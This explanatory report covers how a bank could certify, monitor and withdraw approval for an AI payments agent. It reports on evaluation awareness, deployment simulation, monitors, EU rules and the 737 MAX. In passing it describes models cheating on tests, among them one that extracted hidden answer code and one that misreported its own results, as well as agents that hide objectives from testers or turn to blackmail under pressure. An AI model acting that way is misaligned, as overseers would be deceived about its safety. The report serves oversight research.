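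These results are tentative. They come from a couple of days' work on a single task, which peralice chose because an earlier comparison suggested it would be revealing. But other observations in the post fit the same pattern. Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs on most of peralice's test environments, and in about 10% of runs overall, compared with about 30% for the next best model. It did cheat on a task from a public coding benchmark that was not designed as a trap but had exploitable flaws. On reading some runs more closely, peralice also found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own solutions, which peralice had at first attributed to grader errors.

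The two sets of findings may be compatible, since the prompts, models and tasks all differed. OpenAI told the agent that it was being evaluated but gave no hint of the purpose, whereas peralice told the model that its behaviour was what mattered. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, likewise report that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

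Knowing that an agent recognised a test doesn't tell us which way the result is biased. An agent that wants to pass will be more careful, provided it knows what counts as passing. One that thinks the accounts in the test are fake may see no harm in moving the money. An agent that misjudges the test's purpose can fail while trying to do well, and one trained to act the same way in every situation may not change its behaviour.

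The bias can also depend on what the test measures. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. The estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts, because counting them as successes makes the model look more capable, even though they also make it look less trustworthy. METR also believes that prompt wording affects how often models cheat.

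To find out whether its own agent behaves better or worse when there are signs of testing, the bank would have to vary those signs and keep everything else the same. It could run each forged instruction once in an obviously artificial session and once in a session that is as realistic as possible. If the agent fails more often in the realistic version, the artificial sessions make it look too safe. If the agent completes no forged transfers in either version, the comparison would show no difference, so the bank may have to count preparations for a transfer instead of completed transfers.

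### Replaying real conversations

Instead of making invented sessions more realistic, a developer can begin with real ones. Williams and colleagues describe deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026 and that OpenAI has begun to use in its reviews before release. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, after removing details that identify users.
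2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix the instructions for an AI grader, and use it to count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare.

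The last step makes the method unusual, because ordinary evaluations don't involve predictions that could prove wrong. Williams and colleagues tested their forecasts on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they registered three hypotheses in advance and fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the outcomes. They changed the method once after GPT-5.4's release, so the predictions were blind but not strictly made before release.

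| Registered hypothesis for GPT-5.4 | Result |
|---|---|
| The forecasts beat the assumption that each rate stays as it was for the previous model | Not supported: better for 11 of 20 kinds, but not on average |
| The forecasts beat estimates from OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts | Supported, narrowly: better for 6 of 9 kinds (p = 0.047) |
| No new kind of misbehaviour appears at or above about 3 in 100,000 | Consistent with the search, which found none |

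The failure of the first hypothesis is less damaging than it sounds, because many of GPT-5.4's rates hardly differed from those of the model before it, which made "no change" a hard prediction to beat. For the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than "no change" in eight. Across several releases, 13 changes of that size allowed a comparison with the difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while the difficult prompts did so in seven, which is about chance.

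Its predictions of the rates themselves were rougher, usually within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The worst was too low by a factor of 21. It put calculator hacking at 1.7 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real environment, such as tools that didn't work in quite the same way. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 without those differences.

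Simulated conversations were also about as hard to tell from real use as real conversations were. The table gives the share of GPT-5.2's transcripts that showed each sign of evaluation awareness.

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy labels the transcript a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
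| The model's reasoning mentions an evaluation of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| The model reasons about how it is being overseen or graded | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on the outside world and change it. The bank can't let an untested agent move real money to find out whether it would. Williams and colleagues used a second model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, records of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. Another model then had to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this material, and 49.5% of the time when the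 simulator had all of it, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. A later, more perceptive model might still notice differences that this one missed.

Outside researchers can use the method in a weaker form. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses starting from public conversations, for governments and independent researchers who can't see private ones. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Predictions from the WildChat simulation about which of two models would do better were correct about 64% of the time.

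For the bank, the main limitation is that catastrophic failures are rare. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. It has about a 10% chance of appearing. If the bank replayed 1 million customer conversations without a bad transfer, the rule of three would put an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate of bad transfers, which is 30 times the certificate's limit. Sampling riskier conversations more heavily and correcting for this could help, but only with dangers that past conversations contain. Last year's fraudsters were not trying to deceive this year's agent, and if the agent gains a new ability, such as opening accounts, no old conversation will show how customers or criminals use it.

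### Can behaviour show that a model has no hidden objective?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that some claims lie beyond any behavioural test, however realistic. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that it pursues but conceals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

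1. Behavioural evaluations and red-teaming observe only a model's outputs.
2. A model that has a hidden objective and suppresses it during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.
3. The record therefore cannot verify that a model has no hidden objective.
4. AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence of properties like this one.

They limit the argument's scope because they think behavioural tests are often adequate for measuring bias, robustness to specified changes or narrow limits on what a model can do.

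The premise about outputs is correct, but outputs can include written reasoning as well as final actions. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this sometimes reveals an intention that the action alone would not. Williams and colleagues use such reasoning to detect deception, but they warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to obscure their intent. To the extent that this happens, the written reasoning will add less to the record of actions.

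Some systems conceal their behaviour so well under test that their records are identical to those of safe systems. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emissions controls in full during the test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would only have added more passes. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

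Volkswagen's engineers wrote a switch that worked the same way every time. A model that learned to conceal an objective would have to recognise each test and suppress the objective each time, without having practised on that test. If it failed to do this once in 1,000 sessions, the bank's 3,000 sessions would very probably expose it, provided they were independent. Road tests worked because the software didn't recognise them. Deployment simulation has the same advantage, because a model that can't tell replayed conversations from real ones can't keep its good behaviour for the replays. But it could still wait for something the replays don't contain, such as access to a very large account. Unlike the car software, a language model can also work out from unfamiliar clues that it is being tested.

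Whether a clean record can verify that an agent has no hidden objective depends on what "verify" means. The record cannot prove that there is none, but it can make one less likely. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the bank's agent has a hidden objective that would lead it to steal. Half of such agents would conceal it in every test, and the bank's tests would expose 90% of the other half. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, which lowers the probability from 10% to about 5.8%. Better tests of the same kind could lower it to 5.3% at most, because they would still miss the agents that conceal the objective in every test. A fault that no test can trigger creates the same sort of floor. A more capable model raises the floor, because more of the agents with hidden objectives would be able to conceal them.

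According to The Decoder, METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious cheating reassuring in one respect, because it suggests that testers would also notice more serious problems. If future models misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models may have learned to evade detection. Better training and better concealment would both improve a model's record, so a certifier cannot tell from the improvement alone which has occurred.

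The premise about laws is the most open to dispute. Seth and Sankarapu surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and other instruments, and judged what level of access to a model each one implicitly assumes. They accept that a company may satisfy the letter of a law with documents and internal reviews, without anyone verifying the underlying claim. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human overseers to be able to interpret a system's output correctly but sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be. So these laws may let people mistake paperwork for proof, rather than demand a proof nobody can give. Seth and Sankarapu call such unverified claims "fragile assurance", and stress that they may still be true.

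### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to supplement behavioural tests with three kinds of evidence from the model's internals: linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the model's internal activity; experiments that copy activity from one run into another to see whether the behaviour changes; and comparisons of the model before and after training.

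In one study, probes caught between 95% and 99% of strategically deceptive responses and raised a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. But if only 1 response in 10,000 were deceptive, a certifier who checked 10,000 responses would get about 100 false alarms and one true one, so an alarm would usually be false. Probes for deceptive responses may also miss an agent that is waiting for a better opportunity. If it behaves honestly throughout the test, there may be no deceptive response to detect.

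Looking for the objective itself is more ambitious. Seth and Sankarapu describe a blind exercise in which one group gave a model a hidden objective and other teams tried to discover it. Teams with interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did materially better than a team without access to the data. This is the kind of positive control the bank needs, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the data. A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

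Internal evidence could also show whether recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour. If researchers can locate the activity that represents "this is a test", they can suppress it during the bank's sessions and see whether the agent starts to misbehave. If its behaviour stays the same, there is less reason to suspect that it behaves well only because it recognises the test, provided the researchers have found all of the relevant activity. They can seldom be sure of that, because networks store more concepts than they have neurons and a single neuron helps represent many of them. Seth and Sankarapu agree that interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap on its own.

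Few outsiders could currently use these methods, because they require access to a model's weights and internal activity. Developers have begun to open other parts of the process to outsiders. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, announced in November 2026, in which the research organisation's staff will work at OpenAI's offices and assess how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A bank that buys its agent from a vendor would have to ask the vendor for internal evidence or rely on assessors like Transluce.

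### Evidence that the agent could not do the harm

The bank can avoid some questions about the agent's intentions by showing that the agent lacks an ability it would need for concealment. An agent that couldn't tell tests from real use couldn't choose to behave differently in the two. That argument has already failed for ordinary evaluations, which GPT-5.2 recognised almost every time. It still works for replayed conversations, as long as the bank checks again with each new model that it can't tell them from real use. An agent with no memory between sessions also can't carry out a plan that takes several of them, whatever its intentions. The lack of memory is better evidence than a failed capability test, because the bank can confirm it from the system's design without trusting the agent to try its best.

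Restrictions outside the model depend even less on what the model is like. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which AI agents under pressure resorted to blackmail, and others in which giving them a way to escalate their concerns cut the rate substantially. In their view, such controls compensate for the tendency but don't remove it. That objection is serious for a developer who has to vouch for the model in every possible use, but it matters less to the bank, because its certificate covers money leaving accounts rather than the agent's motives.

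However, the bank needs to recalculate how strong its restrictions are. Its safety case assumed that the agent attempts an unauthorised transfer in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions and that the payment checker lets through at most 1 in 10,000 attempts. The first figure came from behavioural tests, but an agent with a hidden objective might attempt an unauthorised transfer in every session. The same checker would then let through about 1,000 of them a year. To meet the limit without assuming anything about the agent, the checker would have to stop all but 1 in 10 million attempts, including those the agent chose because the checker handles them badly.

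A rule for shutting the agent down would make this easier to achieve. If the bank suspended the agent after 100 blocked attempts, a checker that lets through 1 in 10,000 bad transfers would leave about a 1% chance of one getting through before the suspension.

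## What evidence should undo a certificate

Suspending the agent after 100 blocked attempts is one way to respond to unfavourable evidence. The bank needs similar rules for withdrawing the whole certificate, because the certificate generalises from a sample of sessions. Later evidence can show that a generalisation is wrong even if every observation behind it was correct.

The philosopher John Pollock gives the example of swans in *Defeasible Reasoning*. People who have seen many swans, all of them white, have good reason to conclude that all swans are white. If they then see a black one in Australia, they must give up that conclusion, but they have no reason to doubt that the earlier swans were white. In a deductive argument, rejecting the conclusion requires rejecting a premise. Passing tests never support a certificate deductively, so the bank may have to withdraw it even though all 3,000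 sessions really were clean.

Pollock calls information that overturns a conclusion a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false, as a black swan is for the conclusion that all swans are white. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a conclusion without giving any reason to think it false. Suppose Herbert, an ornithologist, tells us that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom we trust, tells us that Herbert is incompetent. We should stop relying on Herbert, but Simon has given us no evidence that all swans are white. Herbert may have been right by accident.

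For the bank, an unauthorised transfer rebuts the claim that the agent is safe, while finding that the grading software overlooked such transfers undercuts the claim by weakening the evidence for it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) applies this distinction to safety engineering and compares the search for defeaters, which include both kinds of finding, to the search for hazards.

Two pieces of evidence can also defeat each other. In another of Pollock's examples, one reliable person says it is raining and another says it isn't, so we should believe neither until we learn more. The bank faces a similar conflict if a customer denies approving a payment that the bank's records show as approved. It might suspend the agent's access to transfers while it investigates, and decide about the certificate afterwards.

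The bank can use Pollock's distinction to identify which part of its argument has failed, but it needs likelihood ratios to work out how much to lower its confidence.

### One bad transfer

Suppose the bank's engineers want to know whether the agent fails once in 1,000 sessions or once in 10,000, and they begin with even odds. A run of 3,000 clean sessions is about 15 times as probable at the lower rate:

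(0.9999 / 0.999)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 15

After 3,000 clean sessions, the engineers are 94% confident in the lower rate. An unauthorised transfer in the next session would nearly cancel that evidence, because such a failure is ten times as probable at the higher rate. The odds in favour of the lower rate would drop to 1.5 to 1, and the engineers' confidence to 60%.

The damage to the certificate is much greater, because its limit is 1 failure in 10 million sessions. The clean sessions favour that rate over 1 in 1,000 by about 20 to 1, but the failure favours 1 in 1,000 by 10,000 to 1. Together they favour the higher rate by about 500 to 1. Another 9,200 clean sessions would cancel the failure in this comparison, but they would be almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000, which is still far above the limit. To rule out every rate above the limit, the bank would need the 47 million sessions that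 the classical method requires after one failure.

The same failure would mean little in the nine-millionth session. An agent exactly at the limit should have had about one failure by then, and one failure in 9 million sessions is about 300 times as likely at that rate as at 1 in a million. A withdrawal rule should therefore depend on when failures happen as well as how many there are.

A developer may blame a failure on bad luck and ask to continue testing. Zhao and colleagues consider a self-driving car company in this position. If the company starts with 90% confidence that it has met its safety goal, it needs 69 million miles without a death. If a death followed those miles, their formula would require about 1.5 billion more, because the worst-case prior treats a death as such strong evidence that the company has not met its goal.

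Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who accepts that a good system sometimes fails, but who hasn't set a minimum rate for each type of failure. In the worst case, a good system would never fail in the way the assessor has just seen. The assessor's confidence then falls to zero, and no number of clean trials can restore it. The same happens in a staged release based on the belief that the agent is fault-free. The assessor would have to investigate the cause or revise the assumption.

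### When the test is discredited

Suppose instead that nobody has seen a bad transfer, but an audit finds that the grading software misses half of all unsafe sessions. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions would then be caught only about once in 2,000, so its chance of a clean record over the bank's 3,000 sessions would be 22% instead of 5%. The bank had thought that the clean record lowered the odds of such a fault from 1:4 to 1:80, but it lowered them only to about 1:18. The upper bound on the failure rate also doubles to 0.2%.

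This calculation assumes that the grader misses unsafe sessions at random, but a grader may miss every failure of a particular kind. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted errors in the recorded actions of AI agents that work with patients' health records. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check.

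Ghafouri also tested six AI judges. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they couldn't detect errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged about 56% of correct runs as faulty. When they saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they detected most errors and flagged 7% of correct runs. AI judges combined with a rule-based checker that had the full health record caught 97% of the planted errors. The bank's grader should likewise read the ledger rather than the agent's closing message to the customer.

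Grading errors can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared AI judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that, in tests with deliberate attacks, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Their mistakes often inflated the attacks' reported success. The bank has a particular reason to check its own grader, because *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges are generally poor at spotting safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance.

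If the bank kept complete logs, it can regrade the same 3,000 sessions with a reliable grader. If that grader also finds no unauthorised transfers, the evidence is as strong as the bank first thought. If it finds one, the bank also has a rebutting defeater.

Better grading would not help if the vendor had trained the agent on the test scripts. The agent did behave safely in those sessions, but it may have learned the right responses to the scripts without learning to resist fraud. In the worst case, the passing results have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds of a fault return to 1 to 4, their value before testing. They don't rise above that, because training on the scripts is not itself evidence of a fault, although it may make the bank trust the vendor less. If the vendor had trained on the scripts for only 1,800 of the sessions, the other 1,200 would still lower the odds to about 1 to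 13.

Some safety engineers use separate terms for these two problems. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) calls a defeater "undermining" if it makes the evidence unreliable and "undercutting" if it shows a flaw in the step from evidence to claim. The faulty grader is an undermining defeater, and the leaked scripts are an undercutting one. The bank can fix the first problem using its old logs, but it needs new sessions after a leak.

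### Whether withdrawing should take as much evidence as granting

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) show in *Regulation with Experimentation* that it is not always best to withdraw a certificate as soon as the evidence would no longer justify granting it. In their model, a planner is unsure whether an activity is good or bad for society, and pays for tests until confidence in it is high enough to allow it or low enough to abandon it. If the activity goes ahead, the planner keeps learning from it and can stop it later.

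The best confidence level for withdrawing approval lies between the levels for abandoning an activity and for approving it. Evidence too weak to justify approval can therefore justify letting an approved activity continue. In the model, withdrawal is final, so a planner who stops the activity loses its possible benefits and the information it would have produced. If the planner could switch freely between use and testing, the best choice would depend only on current confidence, and the thresholds for approval and withdrawal would be the same.

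The bank can decide when to withdraw a certificate by comparing costs, much as it did for release, when it weighed a $10 million loss against a $100,000 delay and required odds of a fault no higher than 1 to 100. Withdrawing a safe agent that customers already use might cost $500,000, because the bank would have to hire and train staff to replace it, so it should withdraw only when the odds exceed 1 to 20. Odds of 1 to 80 would be too high for a new certificate but low enough to keep an existing one. The discovery about the grader, which raised the odds to 1 to 18, would be just enough for withdrawal.

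Success can bring the threshold back down by leading the bank to use the agent more widely. If the agent now serves five times as many customers and a fault would cost $50 million, the bank should again withdraw at odds above 1 to 100.

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024) find that a regulator should sometimes commit in advance not to re-evaluate an approved activity, when undoing it is costly. Such a commitment makes more sense for company mergers, which are hard to reverse, than for an agent that the bank can switch off in minutes. But the bank can switch it off with little disruption only if it keeps enough staff to handle customers without the agent.

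A lower standard for existing certificates could also favor one of two vendors with identical evidence simply because it was certified earlier. An expiry date limits this advantage if the holder must meet the threshold for a new certificate at renewal.

### Monitoring rules fixed in advance

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that finite testing cannot constrain what happens after observation ends, but monitoring can if it comes with the power to revoke the certificate. The bank should choose its monitoring rule before release, because after a bad transfer its managers could always find a reason not to count it as a failure.

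Any such rule balances false alarms, which interrupt a safe agent, against delay in stopping an unsafe one. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) traces the theory of this trade-off to Page (1954) and Lorden (1971). An analyst can limit the chance of a false alarm, either over a stated period or over the system's whole life, or set the average time before one occurs.

The bank could track the likelihood ratio of a failure rate of 1 in a million to its limit of 1 in 10 million. The ratio starts at 1, each failure multiplies it by 10, and about 2.6 million clean sessions offset one failure. If the bank suspends the agent when the ratio reaches 20, an agent that meets the limit has at most a 5% chance of ever being suspended, by the same inequality that justifies confidence sequences. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) likewise defines a valid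 monitor as one whose chance of ever raising a false alarm is capped.

The rule reacts slowly to faults that appear late. After 5 million clean sessions the ratio has fallen to about 1/90, so a fault that arises then, perhaps because of a new type of fraud, would have to cause four bad transfers before triggering the alarm. The bank can avoid this by never letting the ratio fall below 1, so that two bad transfers close together trigger the alarm. But each reset gives a safe agent another chance to trigger a false alarm, so the 5% lifetime guarantee no longer holds. The bank would have to choose an average time between false alarms instead.

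The table compares three rules, using the version of the ratio that cannot fall below 1. The delays are averages and assume that the bank learns of every bad transfer immediately.

| Rule for suspending the agent | False alarms for an agent exactly at its limit | Delay if the rate rises to 1 in a million | Delay if the rate rises to 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bad transfer | One a year | 5 weeks | Under 1 hour |
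| Ratio reaches 20 | One in 7 years | 11 weeks | Under 2 hours |
| Ratio reaches 200 | One in 60 years | 19 weeks | Under 3 hours |

All three rules stop a severe fault within hours. They differ much more for mild faults, where the strictest rule reacts after one bad transfer on average and the most lenient after about four.

The right rule for raising an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluated monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems likely to fail. In one test, a monitor caught 88% of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and any rate above about 1% outweighed the monitor's benefit. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed model for tracking AI risk, limits the false-alarm rate because aggressive monitoring can become too burdensome. The bank could respond to any single bad transfer with a minor measure, such as requiring customers to confirm every payment by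 phone, and withdraw the certificate only if the ratio reaches 20.

A rule fixed in advance can still be revised later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recording false and missed alarms, and recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. The bank should avoid recalibrating between an alarm and the decision about it.

### What a new version inherits

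Pollock points out that people assume stability in much of their everyday reasoning. Someone checking whether two clock towers agree looks at one and then the other, assuming that the first clock hasn't changed much in between. A certificate likewise depends on today's agent being the one the bank tested. Lee and colleagues note that a vendor may update a model outside the control of the organisation that built its system on it. Even an update that improves the agent undercuts the certificate, because the old sessions are evidence about a different system.

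Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticise the common practice of either reusing all the old evidence after a system changes or discarding all of it. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much to keep. In their example, version A of a self-driving car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The company is 80% confident that version B is no worse than A. To reach 95% confidence about B, it needs another 170 million clean miles, more than twice as many as A needed. This looks paradoxical, because the company would seem to do better by ignoring version A's record.

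This is because the assessor started with different beliefs about the two versions. For A, the assessor was 90% confident that the car met a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. For B, the assessor believes only that B is probably no worse than A. In the worst case, all of the 20% doubt about the update falls on cases where A met the goal, which leaves only 70% confidence that B does. Starting from 70% with no other evidence would require about 190 million miles, so A's record saves about 20 million miles.

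If the bank's old version completed 7.5 million clean sessions and the engineers were initially 90% confident that it was fault-free, the same method gives the following numbers.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean sessions needed for the new version |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 2 million |
| 95% | 7.8 million |
| 80% | 19 million |

If the engineers could justify the same 90% starting confidence for the new version, testing it from scratch would take 7.5 million sessions. So the old record alone reduces testing only if they are more than about 95% sure the update did no harm.

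They could also use both beliefs together, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do in their winter and summer example. The assessor starts 80% confident in the car's safety in each season. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the assessor is 84.4% confident that the car meets its limit in summer, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios raise this to 89.9%. The old evidence adds modestly to confidence when the assessor holds a separate belief about each season. Their example changes the driving conditions but not the software, and they leave software updates to future work.

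### Keeping the safety case current

Lee and colleagues propose a safety case that developers revise with every update. Its central claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe", which the developer supports with a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version, and safety indicators that stay within limits declared beforehand.

The comparison is weak when failures are rare, because it requires only that the new version show no statistically significant decline. Suppose the bank's old version had no failures in 3,000 sessions, and the new one fails on average once in 1,000. In another 3,000 sessions, the new version would have to fail at least five times for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and it has an 82% chance of failing fewer times. The bank should instead require evidence that the new version is at most a stated margin worse than the old one.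 Lee and colleagues use such a margin elsewhere, when they compare an AI system with the human process it replaces.

Small declines can also accumulate. If each version's failure rate may be up to 10% higher than the last, the rate can double in eight updates, so the bank should compare each version with the one it originally certified. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on self-improving robots, similarly warns that a bound on the risk in one round of updates does not bound the risk over the robot's lifetime.

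Data from use can reveal a problem before anyone loses money. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a method from aviation that treats the safety case at release as a prior and uses operating data to update the estimated reliability of each safety barrier. Suppose the bank's payment checker blocks 2,500 unauthorised transfers in the first million sessions, instead of the 1,000 the bank expected. If the checker still lets through only 1 in 10,000 attempts, the estimated rate of unauthorised transfers rises to 2.5 in 10 million sessions, which is above the limit even though every payment so far was authorised.

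The safety case also needs a record of the doubts, or defeaters, that the team considered. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* holds that the team must either refute each defeater or change the argument or the system to overcome it. The case is incomplete until the team has dismissed every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons and assumptions behind each decision. If the bank dismissed the danger of cloned voices because its agent handled only text, recording that reason would help a later team see that it must reopen the question before adding phone calls.

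### When a fix is enough

A fix can restore a certificate quickly if it removes the cause of the problem and leaves the tested behaviour unchanged. How much testing the bank must repeat depends on which part of the argument failed.

| What the bank discovers | What it must do again |
|---|---|
| The payment checker misreads joint accounts | Repair the checker and repeat its proof and tests; the sessions that measured the agent's attempts still count |
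| The grader missed half of the unsafe sessions | Grade the stored sessions again |
| The vendor trained the agent on the test scripts | Run new sessions from scripts the vendor has not seen |
| The agent obeys instructions in attachments, and the vendor retrains it | Test the new version, with credit for the old record only if the bank can show that the new version is probably no worse |
| A bad transfer has no known cause | Find the cause, or run enough clean sessions to outweigh the failure |

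The effects of a repair are easiest to confine in a short conventional program, because engineers can inspect exactly what changed. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, so the bank would need strong evidence before it carried over any of the old sessions.

The bank should also keep each failure on record after fixing its cause, because repaired faults are still evidence of weaknesses in the development process and should lower the engineers' starting confidence in the next version. If their confidence that the agent is fault-free falls from 90% to 50%, the testing required from scratch rises from 7.5 million clean sessions to 29.4 million. The bank would then be better off moving more of the protection into the payment checker than waiting almost three years to recertify the agent.

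## How certificates are suspended, withdrawn and renewed in practice

The bank wrote its own certificate and can withdraw it at any time. Where the law requires a certificate, an outside body usually issues it, and public authorities can overrule both that body and the developer. The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind for AI, although its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply.

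### The EU's rules

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose or is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment under EU law. Systems for most of the listed purposes do not need an outside certificate.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | Longest certificate | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | Four years | 2 December 2027 |
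| Other listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | The provider | None issued | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product | Five years | 2 August 2028 |

The bank's agent would probably not count as high-risk, because moving money for customers is not on the list. If it also evaluated people's creditworthiness, it would be high-risk, but its provider could still assess it without an outside body.

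The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, says compliance has been harder than expected because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late. An independent guide, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the resulting delay at 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. If the standards are still missing in December 2027 and the European Commission has not issued specifications to replace them, every provider of a biometric system will need an outside body to assess the system.

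After a reassessment, a provider can renew a certificate for up to the same period again. The system needs a new assessment sooner if it undergoes a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. A provider certified by an outside body must also tell that body about any planned change that could affect compliance, so the provider first judges which changes matter.

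If a certified system stops meeting the requirements, the certifying body must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. The provider can appeal. National market authorities can separately order a dangerous system off the market, and can act even if it meets every requirement. They rely partly on information from providers, who must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died.

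The Act also covers certifiers that turn out to be unfit, and the procedure is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law. A national authority that withdraws a certifier's designation must have the certifier suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. The other certificates stay valid for nine months only if an authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another certifier takes them over at once and finishes its own assessment within a year. This is a sensible way to treat discredited evidence, because a certificate can lapse without proof that the system is dangerous, but a system that is probably sound can keep running during the reassessment.

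### The Boeing 737 MAX

No authority has yet had to use these powers against a high-risk AI system, but aviation regulators have long had similar ones. In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner that had been in service since the 1960s. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for the certificate did not know the full extent of the change.

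On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 189 people. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling such a malfunction. In December it estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

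An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the EU on 12 March. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no basis for grounding it, but did so the next day, when satellite data and wreckage showed that the flight had behaved like the Lion Air MAX that crashed in October 2018. The MAX had by then made roughly half a million flights. An airliner that crashed once in 10 million flights would have about a 1 in 800 chance of two or more crashes in that many flights, so two crashes alone were strong evidence against the certificate, even before anyone had matched the flight paths.

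The FAA lifted the grounding 20 months later, on 18 November 2020, on these conditions:

- Boeing had to make MCAS compare two sensors, act only once each time it was triggered, and never overpower the pilots.
- Boeing and the airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before it returned to service.
- Pilots had to train for the malfunction in a simulator.

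The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of approving each newly built MAX for flight. Europe followed the United States in letting the MAX return to service in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

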